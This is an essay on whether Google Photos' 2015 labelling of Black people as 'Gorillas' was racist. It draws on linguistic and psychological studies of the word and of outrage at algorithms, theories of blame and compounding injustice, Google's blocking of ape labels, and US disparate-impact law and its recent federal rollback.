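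This partly answers Blum, who fears that if "racist" is used widely, people will have to choose between calling something racist and treating it as nothing much to worry about. People already write "slightly racist", "very racist" and "extremely racist", so they can apply the word to small wrongs without treating them as large ones. But listeners may give "slightly" little weight, and someone who learns that a colleague has called him slightly racist may still take it badly.

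Liao and Hansen also asked whether something must be racist in every respect to count as racist. They think "racist" works like "sick", which applies to a person with just one illness, rather than like "healthy", which requires being well in every respect. They found a writer who described an action as "racist in effect if not in intention". If they are right, an ordinary speaker could call the folder racist because of its effect alone.

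The evidence for this is weaker. Their test depends on the word "except". We can say "She's not sick except for having high blood pressure", but "She's sick except for having normal blood pressure" sounds wrong. They found one real sentence of the first kind about racism ("I'm not a racist except for the company I keep") and judged the others by how they sounded. "In effect" can also mean "as good as", as when someone is in effect the manager but doesn't have the job. A person who calls a rule racist in effect might therefore mean that it is almost racist, but not quite, though the words "if not in intention" make that reading less likely.

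### Whether the word has widened or weakened

Robert Miles thought that people had once applied "racism" only to individuals and beliefs, and that scholars and activists extended it to institutions in the 1960s. In *Conceptual Inflation*, Liao and Hansen (2026) checked this for the adjective "racist" in a historical collection of American texts. Among the clear cases before 1967, they counted 20 uses about institutions and 21 about individuals. The earliest clear institutional use is from 1942 and is about courts that tried Black men for rape. The earliest clear use about a person came six years later.

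That is a small sample, but it makes Miles's history doubtful. However, the institutions in the sample include Hitler's laws of 1935, South African apartheid and the US Army's racial quotas. People designed all of these to treat races differently. So the early examples support applying the word to things other than persons, but they don't show that speakers would have applied it where nobody had a racist purpose.

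The word "racist" has become more frequent in newspapers and academic writing. This doesn't by itself show that its meaning has changed, since people may be noticing or discussing racism more. But meanings can widen as the original cases become rarer. Liao and Hansen cite an experiment in which people sorting coloured dots began to call some purple dots blue when there were fewer blue ones.

Hansen and Liao looked for such a change in *Measuring conceptual inflation* (2024), which reports three studies comparing people of different ages. Linguists use this method because people tend to keep the meanings they learned when young, so differences between age groups can reveal a change over time. The studies found equivocal evidence that the word now covers slightly more, and no evidence that it has lost moral force. In *Are we over-using terms like ‘far-right’, ‘racist’ and ‘fascist’?* (The Irish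 Times, 2024), Hansen said that older people used the word more selectively than people under 30, but that every group thought "racist" was about the worst thing a person could be called.

A known weakness of the method is that people may also change how they use a word as they get older. Today's 25-year-olds could become more selective by 60. Even so, the result counts against the idea that wider use has already weakened the word. If anything, it suggests that the word covers many small wrongs and still hurts as much as ever, so it will sometimes hurt people more than they deserve.

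Hansen advises people to say exactly what is racist about a remark or a policy, rather than to use the word less. In Google's case, this would mean saying whether one objects to the label, the testing or the engineers' attitudes.

Judging by studies of usage, people who say that calling the folder racist is simply bad English are probably wrong. But it doesn't follow that people should use a word the way they generally do. Liao and Hansen accept this, and say their findings don't settle whether racism is fundamentally in people or in structures. Tommie Shelby once conceded that his broad definition gave less weight to everyday usage, but defended it because he thought it more useful for opposing racism. Critics of the broad meaning can argue for a narrower one in the same way, as long as they admit they are proposing a change.

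### Intent and harm

People may use a word broadly and still care a lot about intent when they judge a particular case. Swim, Scott and colleagues (2003) tested this in four experiments, reported in *The Role of Intent and Harm in Judgments of Prejudice and Discrimination*. Participants were more likely to call a person prejudiced and the behaviour discriminatory when the person had acted intentionally. When the intent was uncertain, they relied on how much harm the behaviour had done. The harm affected their view of the behaviour, which then affected their view of the person, though they judged the person more cautiously.

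Many people seem to have reacted to the folder in a similar order, calling the label racist before they knew what caused it but rarely calling any particular engineer racist. But the experiments were about gender discrimination by people, so they are only a rough guide to how people judge a racial insult from a program.

Swim and colleagues also found that the targets of the behaviour gave more weight to harm. This gives some reason to expect that in racial cases Black people, who are more often the targets of racism, will give more weight to harm and white people will give more to intent. But averages for racial groups can mislead. *Is psychology getting race wrong?* (Dolan, 2025) reports research that found as much disagreement about racism within racial categories as between them. Terry Mango's reaction to the H&M hoodie is an example of disagreement within a group.

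People also have a typical case of discrimination in mind. *Definitional boundaries of discrimination* (2022) summarizes earlier research that found this case involves a white person's physical or symbolic violence against a Black person. People often imagine the offender as violent and irrational, or as ignorant, and treat an intention to harm as especially strong evidence of discrimination. The folder resembles the typical case because the ape comparison is a well-known form of symbolic violence, but it differs sharply because there is no offender. That may be one reason why people who agree about the facts can have such different first reactions.

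### Less outrage at algorithms

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues compared reactions to discrimination by machines and by people in eight studies. Most concerned a fictional technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its selection process gave women lower ratings. Some participants read that a human resources specialist gave the ratings, and others read that a self-learning algorithm did. The rest of the story was the same.

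In the first study, 230 Americans judged how much prejudice had motivated the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 72 for the specialist and 54 for the algorithm. Participants also thought the algorithm was more objective (51 versus 25) and its ratings somewhat less discriminatory (80 versus 89), although both had treated women the same way.

In the second study, with 770 people, average outrage at the discrimination was 73 for the human specialist and 61 for the algorithm. In a statistical analysis, the difference in perceived prejudice accounted for nearly all of the gap. The averages were 0.42 standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d*). If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a random person who read about the specialist would be more outraged than a random person who read about the algorithm about 62 per cent of the time. The effect is real but modest, and many people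 were very angry with the algorithm.

Bigman and colleagues first ran this study with 240 people and found no statistically significant difference in outrage. They then registered a plan to add more participants. Adding people after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely, but they disclosed it, and five further studies found the same effect. The largest, with 1,503 people in Britain, had an effect size of only 0.26. Of the two that dealt with race, one had 122 participants and an effect size of 0.80, and the other had 240 participants and an effect size of 0.39. The second figure is probably closer to the true effect size, because the smaller study's estimate is less precise.

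The results were different when participants judged the company. In a study of 458 people, before any mention of discrimination, average outrage at the company was 24 if it used an algorithm to screen applicants and 11 if it used a person. After participants learned of the discrimination, the averages were 65 and 60, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Outrage rose less in the algorithm group, as Bigman and colleagues had predicted, but those participants did not end up less angry with the company. A company in Google's position therefore can't count on much sympathy just because a program made the mistake. In another study, which asked about blame and punishment as well as anger, participants judged a discriminating company slightly less harshly if it had used an algorithm (54 against 60).

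Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, average outrage at discrimination was 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when a human was responsible and 6.2 when an algorithm was. The gap was larger among those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI, and there was no reliable gap among those who considered themselves least knowledgeable. If the same is true elsewhere, the people who build AI systems may be among the least outraged when one discriminates.

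Participants in the first study gave the algorithm 54 out of 100 for prejudice, which is surprisingly high for a thing without a mind. The score was based on agreement with four statements, including that the algorithm "dislikes women" and that it "is sexist". Perhaps participants were thinking of the people who made it. If "sexist" works as Liao and Hansen think "racist" does, a person could also agree that the algorithm "is sexist" because of its results, without attributing any motive to it.

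Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, report the opposite result. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought that sexism motivated an algorithm more than it motivated a human who did the same thing. The paper was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than the longer series of studies. But Bigman worked on both, so it is hard to attribute the conflict to rivalry between research teams. The size of the difference, and perhaps its direction, may depend on details of the story.

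None of these experiments used an insulting label. Participants assumed that the human specialist was prejudiced even though hiring decisions can have many innocent explanations, such as a candidate's experience or skills. There would be far fewer innocent explanations for a person who looked at two Black friends and filed them under "Gorillas". People would therefore probably see a bigger difference in prejudice between a human and a machine over that label than over hiring, though nobody seems to have tested this.

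These results help predict whom people will blame, but they don't show that people are right to be less outraged by machines. The women in the story lost the same jobs in both versions. Bigman and colleagues worry that weaker outrage could make people less likely to act together against discrimination. Participants were right to be less outraged on an attitude account, if they judged the motives correctly, but they may have been too lenient on an account based on outcomes.

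### Intentions and outcomes

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo and colleagues gave people stories in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. They concluded that people judge other people by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. This can seem to contradict what Bigman and colleagues found, because if people judge machines by outcomes, a discriminating algorithm might be expected to cause at least as much outrage as a person.

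The two findings are compatible because the comparison depends on what people assume about the human. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bad outcome causes 60 points of anger if a machine is responsible and 40 if a person is, and that a person's bad motive adds another 40. A person who seems prejudiced then draws 80 points, more than the machine, while a person who plainly made an honest mistake draws only 40. People could therefore be more forgiving of algorithms in hiring, where they suspect humans of prejudice, and less forgiving of them in accidents.

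Bigman and colleagues found that people were more outraged at a hiring algorithm when its creators were men at a company known for sexist practices. This conflicts with the strict claim that only outcomes matter, because then it would make no difference who had programmed the machine. People seem to judge the machine partly by its makers, at least when told about them.

People are much worse at working out for themselves how a machine came to be biased. *Racial bias in AI training data* (2025) describes three experiments in which 769 people saw a prototype that recognised emotions in faces. Information about whether the training pictures represented different races generally did little to make them suspect bias, although Black participants thought the system more biased when all the unhappy faces in the training data were Black. Participants did notice bias when the system performed worse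 for one race.

Most users probably wouldn't have asked about Google's sample images, as Alciné did, and would have had only the label to judge by. A company can therefore easily avoid criticism of poor training data until its system makes an embarrassing mistake. People may then suspect the data or the staff without much evidence about either.

### The race people attribute to AI

People may also associate the machine itself with a race. In *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper in the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026) found that people tend to associate AI with white people even when it has no face, voice or name. *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers first asked 459 American adults, with equal numbers of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic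 participants, to choose one of six racial groups for each of six technologies, including AI, a robot and a chatbot. On average, participants chose "White" for 72 per cent of the technologies, compared with the roughly 17 per cent expected from random answers.

A list of races prompts people to pick one, so the researchers let another 465 people write whatever they liked. These participants named a race for 75 per cent of the technologies, and 71 per cent of those answers were "White", or about 53 per cent of all answers. The pattern did not depend on the participants' own race. The researchers still asked about racial groups, so the results don't show that people think about race when they use a photo app.

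The association may affect how people treat AI. In later studies, participants who saw AI as white tended to trust its recommendations more. They also gave less intellectually demanding work to systems supposedly trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to identical systems supposedly trained on data from white or unspecified people. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz suggest that people may connect intelligence and technical skill with whiteness, or that they may be thinking of who programs and uses AI.

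These results are only weeks old, and nobody seems to have repeated them with people using a working chatbot. Research on robots also gives some reason for caution. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* describes a study in which more than 1,000 Americans matched robots' colours to their jobs, but reports that researchers disagree about whether such biases persist outside the laboratory.

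If the association does persist, its effect on a case like Alciné's is hard to predict. People who think of a photo app as white might take its label as an old insult from a white speaker, and be angrier. But if they also think of the app as clever and objective, they might more readily accept the label as an honest mistake.

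## Who is answerable when nobody meant it

The Brussels Times' *Is AI racist?* (2026) reports opposite answers from two Belgian experts. Patrick Charlier, director of Unia, the country's public anti-discrimination body, told a broadcaster in June that "Artificial intelligence can be racist." Hugues Bersini, a professor of computer science in Brussels, thinks it can't, because racism involves taking a position or having negative feelings towards foreigners, and AI has neither feelings nor intentions. He also objects that calling AI racist "amounts to absolving software developers", whom he considers the only people truly responsible.

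Bersini's first point is a short version of an attitude account of racism. His second doesn't depend on the first, because someone who thinks software can be racist might still worry that saying so lets people avoid blame.

### Whether the word excuses anyone

An inspector who calls a bridge unsafe doesn't excuse the engineer who designed it. After such a finding, people usually look for whoever approved the drawings. Similarly, people who call redlining racist don't usually mean that the bankers were innocent.

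Bersini's inference seems to depend on the premise that there is a fixed amount of blame, so that blaming the machine leaves less for the people. But Bersini himself says that AI has no feelings or intentions, and a thing without either can't be to blame. So on his own view, calling the output racist should leave the developers just as responsible as before.

He may still be right about how people talk. A sentence with a program as its subject doesn't need to mention a person, and Facebook's phrase "an algorithmic error" didn't mention one. In one of the experiments by Bigman and colleagues, participants judged a discriminating company slightly less harshly if it had used an algorithm. But they weren't responding to anyone calling the algorithm racist, and nobody seems to have tested how that word affects people's judgments. "Glitch" would probably distract people from the developers at least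 as well, and a company would much prefer it to "racist".

It also seems wrong to hold only developers responsible. Bersini says that AI reflects humanity partly through its data, which suggests that the people who produced the data contributed to the result. Élise Degrave, a professor of digital law at Namur, gives the example of an administration that tells an algorithm to look for fraud first in a poor neighbourhood. The official who gave that instruction is surely more to blame than the programmer who carried it out. At Google, the engineers who trained the classifier may not have decided when to release it or how many people would try it first.

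### Wrong outputs, blame and repair

People who ask whether an output was racist are often asking three other questions: whether the output was wrong, whether anyone is to blame for it, and whether anyone has to put it right. They tend to answer all three at once, although a yes to one doesn't settle the next.

Suppose a museum hangs a donated banner with an inscription that none of the staff can read, after a competent translator found nothing wrong with it. A visitor then recognises one of the words as a regional slur against her people. Her complaint is legitimate and the museum has to take the banner down, but nobody was careless. If the translator had instead known about the slur and kept quiet as a joke, he would be to blame. He would still be to blame if the banner burned that night and nobody could trace the visitor, though there might be nothing left to put right.

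People can also be to blame when nothing goes wrong. If two companies release equally untested photo apps and only one app ever gives a customer an insulting label, the companies are still equally careless. The offensiveness of a label is therefore a poor measure of how careless the app's makers were.

Google accepted in June 2015 that the label was wrong and that the company had to remove it, but it said much less about blame. Alciné was asking about blame, or at least about what caused the label, when he wrote that the problem was the "why".

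### Negligence and indifference

A negligent person often hasn't thought of the risk, whereas an indifferent one knows about it and doesn't much mind. Neither intends any harm.

Whether the fault is racist depends partly on whether it came from indifference or negligence. Peterson lists disregard among racist feelings, alongside hatred, disgust and contempt, and Garcia counts it too, so indifference to people because of their race is racist even on an attitude account. Simple negligence is not racist on such an account. Blum complains in *What Do Accounts of "Racism" Do?* that philosophers have made all racial wrongs seem wrong for the same reason, which makes it hard to understand failures that come from thoughtlessness or cultural insensitivity. "Thoughtless" may well be the best word for what happened at Google, though it sounds too mild to the people affected.

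We sometimes blame people for failing to think of something. We blame a driver who forgets to look in his mirror, for example, because looking is part of driving. Whether we should blame Google in the same way depends on whether trying the app on dark-skinned people was an equally ordinary part of releasing it.

One way to tell negligence from indifference is to see what people do when they learn of the harm. Zunger's quick reply to Alciné is good evidence that he cared. It is weaker evidence that whoever planned the tests months earlier did, and the publicity gave everyone at Google a reason to hurry whether or not they cared.

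Some years after 2015, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. A person who worked at Google at the time told The New York Times that the company rushed to fix the fault before customers had the product. Google had apparently learned to look for this kind of mistake, although it was still making it.

### Whether Google could have foreseen the error

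There is a good case that anyone who looked at the evidence in 2015 could have foreseen that an app with animal names among its labels might attach one to a Black person. Film, webcams and face-recognition software had all worked poorly on dark skin, and Flickr's new tagging system had just labelled a Black man as an ape. Comparing Black people to apes was also a centuries-old insult.

On the other hand, most of the earlier devices had failed differently, by missing dark faces or showing them badly. Someone who knew only about those failures would expect Google Photos to leave a Black woman's picture unlabelled. The app had a great many labels, any of which might offend somebody when paired with the wrong picture, and the pairing that went wrong now looks obvious because we know it happened. The Flickr case was the clearest warning, but it came so shortly before the Google Photos mistake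 that there was probably no time to collect new pictures and retrain the classifier.

Google had time to switch off a word, however. It did so within about a day once it had a reason to, and would have needed no longer beforehand. The difficulty was in thinking to list the animal names that racists commonly use for people, because the list is short and somebody could have written it in an afternoon.

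Negligence doesn't usually require anyone to foresee the exact accident. A builder who leaves a hole in the pavement is careless even if he couldn't have guessed who would fall in or how badly they would be hurt. Google's engineers needed only to suspect that their software might do badly on dark skin and that some of its mistakes might be insulting.

Even a proper test might have missed this mistake. If the classifier gave the label to one in 1,000 photographs of Black people, a test on 3,000 such photographs, unrelated to one another, would have had a 95 per cent chance of producing the label at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If the rate was one in 100,000, the chance would have been only 3 per cent. The two former employees who said that too few staff tried the feature may still be right that the testing was too limited.

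Google could probably have foreseen the general risk, though perhaps not the particular label. This justifies criticising the company for testing too little on dark-skinned people, but it doesn't show that Google ignored a danger it had recognised.

### The duty not to compound an injustice

The history of the ape comparison might also create a duty of its own. Hellman's book on discrimination focused on acts that demean. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) defends a separate principle, that the fact that an action will compound a prior injustice is a moral reason against it.

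Hellman's main example is Amy, whose partner has abused her. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely than other women to die within the year, so a life insurer that sets accurate prices will charge Amy more. The insurer had nothing to do with the abuse, but if it charges the higher price, Amy suffers financially as well as physically because of what her partner did. Hellman thinks this should make the insurer hesitate.

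An actor compounds an injustice if two conditions hold: its action makes the harm of the injustice worse or more lasting, and the actor involves itself in the injustice by taking it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting. If Aliyah's skills are poor because the state unjustly underfunded her school, an employer who rejects her for those skills meets the second condition, even without rejecting her for having been a victim.

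Eidelson (2021) calls these the "amplifying" and "mixing" elements in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, and recounts Hellman's example of a case with only the amplifying element. An entrepreneur opens a shop near a competitor who is struggling after a robbery. This makes the robbery's effects worse, but it doesn't compound the injustice unless the entrepreneur opened the shop because of the robbery or the competitor's difficulties.

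The "Gorillas" folder plausibly meets the first condition, because it made Alciné and his friend the targets of an insult that people had long used to defend slavery and colonial rule. The second condition is harder to meet. Google didn't do anything to them because of past racism or its effects, so the company looks more like the entrepreneur than the insurer. If the program had learned the comparison from racist captions, the case would fit the condition better, because the program would have based its label on a product of racism. But the program wouldn't have treated the captions as a reason in the way an insurer does, and nobody at Google is known to have chosen to rely on such captions.

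Hellman discusses a similar case among her examples of injustices that make data inaccurate. In it, face recognition works badly on Black people because developers trained it on too few of them. She counts this as an injustice in the data only if the shortage was due to injustice, and she notes that even then the researchers' own behaviour caused it. If the same is true of Google, it would be answerable for its own injustice, and saying that it compounded somebody else's would add little.

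Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. He suggests that Hellman's examples move us largely because we shouldn't make things worse for people who are already worse off through no fault of their own. That concern doesn't depend on what anybody took as a reason, or on whether the people's disadvantage came from a wrong or from bad luck. Hellman is open to the idea that we should also avoid compounding misfortune, but she is more confident about injustice.

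His alternative fits the photo label more easily, because we needn't decide whether the company's program "took" racism as a reason. A company has a reason to be especially careful when it knows that an insult will fall on people who already put up with many others. But the label would have been just as objectionable if Alciné had been well off in most respects.

Hellman's principle is more useful before a program is trained than afterwards. She requires only good reason to think that an action will compound an injustice, not certainty, and she says that the reason against acting is stronger the more likely this is. A developer about to train a classifier on text from the web has good grounds to expect racist comparisons in that text, and so has a reason to filter them out or check for them later. Other considerations can outweigh that reason, but the developer can't say that the old insults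 don't concern the company.

### Oblique blame

Most people who work on a large program didn't create it. An engineer who joined the Photos team in 2016 had no part in the original mistake but might have been able to make another less likely. *That's (Also) Racist!*, the dissertation that defends calling many kinds of things racist, has a proposal for people in her position.

It introduces "oblique blame" as a way to hold people accountable for addressing racist things that aren't agents, such as norms, policies and institutions. Unlike ordinary blame, which starts with what a person did, oblique blame starts with the racist thing and extends to a person who ought to have changed it, whether or not she made it. For example, if a hospital's rules are racist, a new director who leaves them alone for years can't defend herself by pointing out that her predecessor wrote them.

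This fills a gap that Bersini worries about. Calling the classifier racist helps us find the people responsible instead of hiding them, because we can then ask who could have changed it. The answer will include managers and later engineers as well as the original developers.

Nearly everyone could do something about some racist institution, so there is a risk of blaming too many people. A user who learned about the mistake and kept storing her pictures with Google could hardly have fixed the classifier. It seems reasonable to expect more from people with the authority to make changes, and much less from people who would have to give up their jobs to do so.

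They also have to know that something needs changing. According to the dissertation, we often can't tell when we are responsible, because our ways of deciding whom to believe tend to exclude the testimony of people of colour. It calls this the Knowledge Problem and suggests changing those ways, using norms borrowed from activist groups.

In the photo cases, Google and Facebook each acted after someone posted a screenshot publicly. A user with fewer followers might have got no answer. When reporters asked Google about the problem in 2018, a spokesperson pointed to a feature that lets users report mistakes. That feature is useful, but users have to receive an insult before they can report it.

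### The blocked labels

Google's visible remedy was to stop the app from using certain words. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test on 40,000 pictures, many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It could still find baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans, as well as capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking the four words.

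In May 2023, The New York Times tested Google's and Apple's photo apps on 44 pictures. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans. Baboons and orangutans had come up five years earlier, so Google seems to have widened the block since. Apple's app had the same gap, although it found a picture of Gorilla Tape from the writing on it. Both apps recognised lemurs, which are primates but look much less like people.

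It is uncertain whether the block remains in 2026, because nobody appears to have published a test with apes since then. The Museum of Failure says in its exhibit text *Google PHOTOS* that the block was still there nearly a decade after 2015, but it doesn't describe a test of its own. Search in Google Photos has also changed, and now includes Ask Photos, which uses Google's Gemini models to answer questions in ordinary language. People who don't opt in keep the classic search, according to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*.

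Two reports hint that some form of block may remain. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, mentions complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The users blame poor software, but a blocked word would look much the same to them. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user who got no results for "cannabis" or "marijuana" in either kind of search, although "hemp" brought up the expected pictures. Google evidently still restricts some words in the app, but neither report shows that "gorilla" is one of them.

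### Repair, concealment and prudence

The Museum of Failure says the problem "wasn't solved it was silenced", and that Google blocked the words instead of retraining the system or rethinking its data. The second claim goes too far, since Google spokesman Michael Marconi said in 2023 that the company had improved its technology by working with experts and diversifying its pictures. But outsiders could not check this, because with the words blocked they could not see whether the app would still make the mistake.

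Other Google products give some indirect evidence. When The New York Times showed a gorilla to Google Lens, which searches the web with pictures, Lens didn't name the animal but brought up photographs of other gorillas. The software could apparently recognise gorillas, but this test didn't show whether it would mistake a Black person for one.

Kayser-Bril came closer to that test, using cartoon characters. In most cases, darkening a character's skin made Google's image-labelling service tag it as an animal instead of a human. Because only the skin had changed, the composition of the picture can't explain the difference. Google called one such result unacceptable and said it was investigating. Kayser-Bril concludes that the problem is a continuation of more than two centuries of institutional racism, and not a bug anyone can fix. But he also says that nobody can identify the precise causes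 without an independent audit, and until they are identified, we can't know that they are unfixable.

The block is easy to defend as a precaution because a wrong label does much more harm than a missing one. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and helped found its Ethical AI group, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She pointed out that with billions of users, even a mistake that happens to one person in a billion will happen to somebody. Shah puts the number of monthly users at over 1.5 billion. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of such a label every month, there would be about 18 cases a year.

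Google has treated another offensive mistake differently. In 2020 its image-labelling service tagged a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun", but as a "tool" when the hand had a light overlay. The company apologised, and has since shown "gun" only when the software is highly certain. Google therefore kept the label, accepting that it will sometimes be wrong. It may think the gorilla label worse, or may have learned that it attracts worse publicity. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, suspected in 2023 that Google and Apple could by then tell apes from people but didn't want to risk their reputations. Withholding the gorilla label protected both users and the company, so we can't tell from that decision which mattered more.

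A list of blocked words also catches only the insults somebody has thought of. In WIRED's test, a search for "African american" returned only a picture of grazing antelope. The system had probably matched the word "African" clumsily, but it still showed an animal to someone looking for Black people, and blocking the names of apes couldn't prevent that. Google's search summaries may have a similar weakness. Capoccia (2026) reported in *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* that some answers still showed racial bias after the company said it had dealt with the summaries' hostile answers about nationalities.

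A deeper fix can cause new harm, because a company may exploit some Black people while trying to treat others better. In 2019 Google wanted data on more dark-skinned faces for a phone feature, and contractors it had hired to collect it reportedly targeted homeless people and students. Google executives called this "very disturbing".

The block stopped the insult, which was what Google most urgently owed its users. But it left unanswered Alciné's question about which pictures the system had learned from, and in 2023 he said he would "forever have no faith in this A.I." Google could have kept the words blocked and still let independent auditors, of the kind Degrave recommends, test the underlying classifier and publish its error rates. The public would then have learned whether the fault remained, without any user seeing another such label.

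## What the law asks about intent

Courts and legislatures have given different answers, sometimes within one country, on whether racial discrimination requires intent. This is partly because they were also deciding who may sue, what each side must prove and how much disruption a rule would cause. Most of their rules concern jobs, loans, homes and public services. Google's label denied Alciné none of these, so nearly all of the rules are hard to apply to it.

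### Griggs, Davis and the four-fifths rule

American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, as when a manager throws away applications from Black people. A plaintiff has to prove that motive. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, without a good enough reason for it.

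The second idea comes from a case about a power station in North Carolina. Until 1965 the Duke Power Company let Black employees there work only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other operating departments. Then Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination, took effect. The same day, the company began to require two aptitude tests, as well as a high school diploma, of anyone it hired outside the labour department. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men.

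In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees, even though the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate and the company was paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Court held that good intentions do not excuse requirements that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and have no demonstrated connection with doing the job. Employees without diplomas had been doing the work well. But unequal results alone did not make a requirement unlawful, and an employer could keep a test that measured fitness for the job.

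Federal agencies later adopted the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for spotting such results (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). They compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and generally treat anything below 80 per cent of that rate as a sign of adverse impact. If 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another pass a test, the second group's rate is half the first's, well below the 80 per cent threshold. The second group would need a pass rate of at least 48 per cent to reach it.

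A low ratio doesn't by itself make the test unlawful, because the employer can still show that the test is related to the job. The ratio also doesn't account for the number of applicants. If six of ten applicants pass in one group and three of ten in the other, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 37 per cent of the time.

The four-fifths rule would be a poor check on a photo app. Suppose an app labels one in 1,000 pictures of Black people "gorilla", and one in 100,000 pictures of white people. The insult is 100 times as common for Black people. But 99.9 per cent of pictures of Black people and 99.999 per cent of pictures of white people don't get the label, a ratio of more than 0.999, so the app would pass if an engineer applied the rule to these success rates.

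Title VII covers employment, and Alciné was a customer. Another federal statute protects the right to make contracts regardless of race, but it forbids only intentional discrimination.

Five years after *Griggs*, the Court refused to apply the same standard to constitutional claims. Two Black men whom the Washington, D.C., police had rejected challenged Test 21, a test of verbal skill on which recruits had to score at least 40 out of 80. Black applicants were four times as likely as white ones to fail it. But 44 per cent of new recruits were Black, the department had made efforts to recruit Black officers, and nobody claimed that it had discriminated on purpose. The Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that an official act isn't unconstitutional solely because it affects one race more than another. It must also have a discriminatory purpose, though unequal effects can be evidence of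 one.

In a 1979 case about job preferences for veterans, the Court explained that "purpose" means acting at least partly because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. This definition seems narrower than even Garcia's attitude account of racism, because it probably wouldn't cover the officials in his subway example, who wanted only the money.

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection restrains governments, not private companies, so it didn't apply to Google. If a public library had used the same classifier on its photographs, a Black visitor whom it labeled a gorilla would have had to show that officials chose the software at least partly because it would do this to Black people, and he would almost certainly have lost.

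It would be odd to conclude that racism requires intent in a police department but not in a power company. In *Davis*, the Court gave a more practical reason for the legal difference, which is that a rule that didn't require intent could cast doubt on many tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden poor people more, and so on average burden Black people more. That may be a good reason for judges to be cautious, but it doesn't bear on whether racism itself requires intent.

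### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. The order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), directed agencies to give such cases low priority and to review those already under way. It also directed the Attorney General to begin repealing the relevant regulations under Title VI, which forbids racial discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. The stated reason was that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race.

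In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did best. The city threw out the results, partly for fear of a disparate-impact suit. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that throwing them out was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city didn't have strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel relies on this case in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a 9 June opinion advising the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The opinion treats disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out" practices that were probably intended to discriminate. Under this reading, an employer needs only a rational business reason for a practice, and courts should presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related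 to the job. The employee must show which practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer.

On this reading, an employer whose test has pass rates of 60 per cent for one group and 30 per cent for another would usually not be liable unless a rejected applicant identified an equally good test with a smaller gap. Refusing to adopt that test would then suggest a hidden motive. In effect, the opinion treats a rule about consequences as a rule about evidence of intent.

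This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court accepted that there was no discriminatory intent but still ruled against the company. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intent, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced its tests on the day the law took effect. That is a quite persuasive reading of the history, but the Court didn't base its decision on it.

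The Department of Justice (2025) also removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025. The Education Department followed in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Department of Transportation has adopted a similar rule, and so has the health department (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, gave up disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

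The four-fifths rule, part of a set of guidelines that four federal bodies adopted in 1978, may also be withdrawn. NT Lakis reports in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* that the government's personnel office dropped its references to the guidelines on 31 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

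Agencies can't repeal a statute, however, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The June opinion leaves private lawsuits and state laws in place, as the National Law Review notes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, fourteen state attorneys general say these protections are still enforceable. Two organisations also sued on 29 October over the consumer finance bureau's narrowing of its fair-lending rules, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

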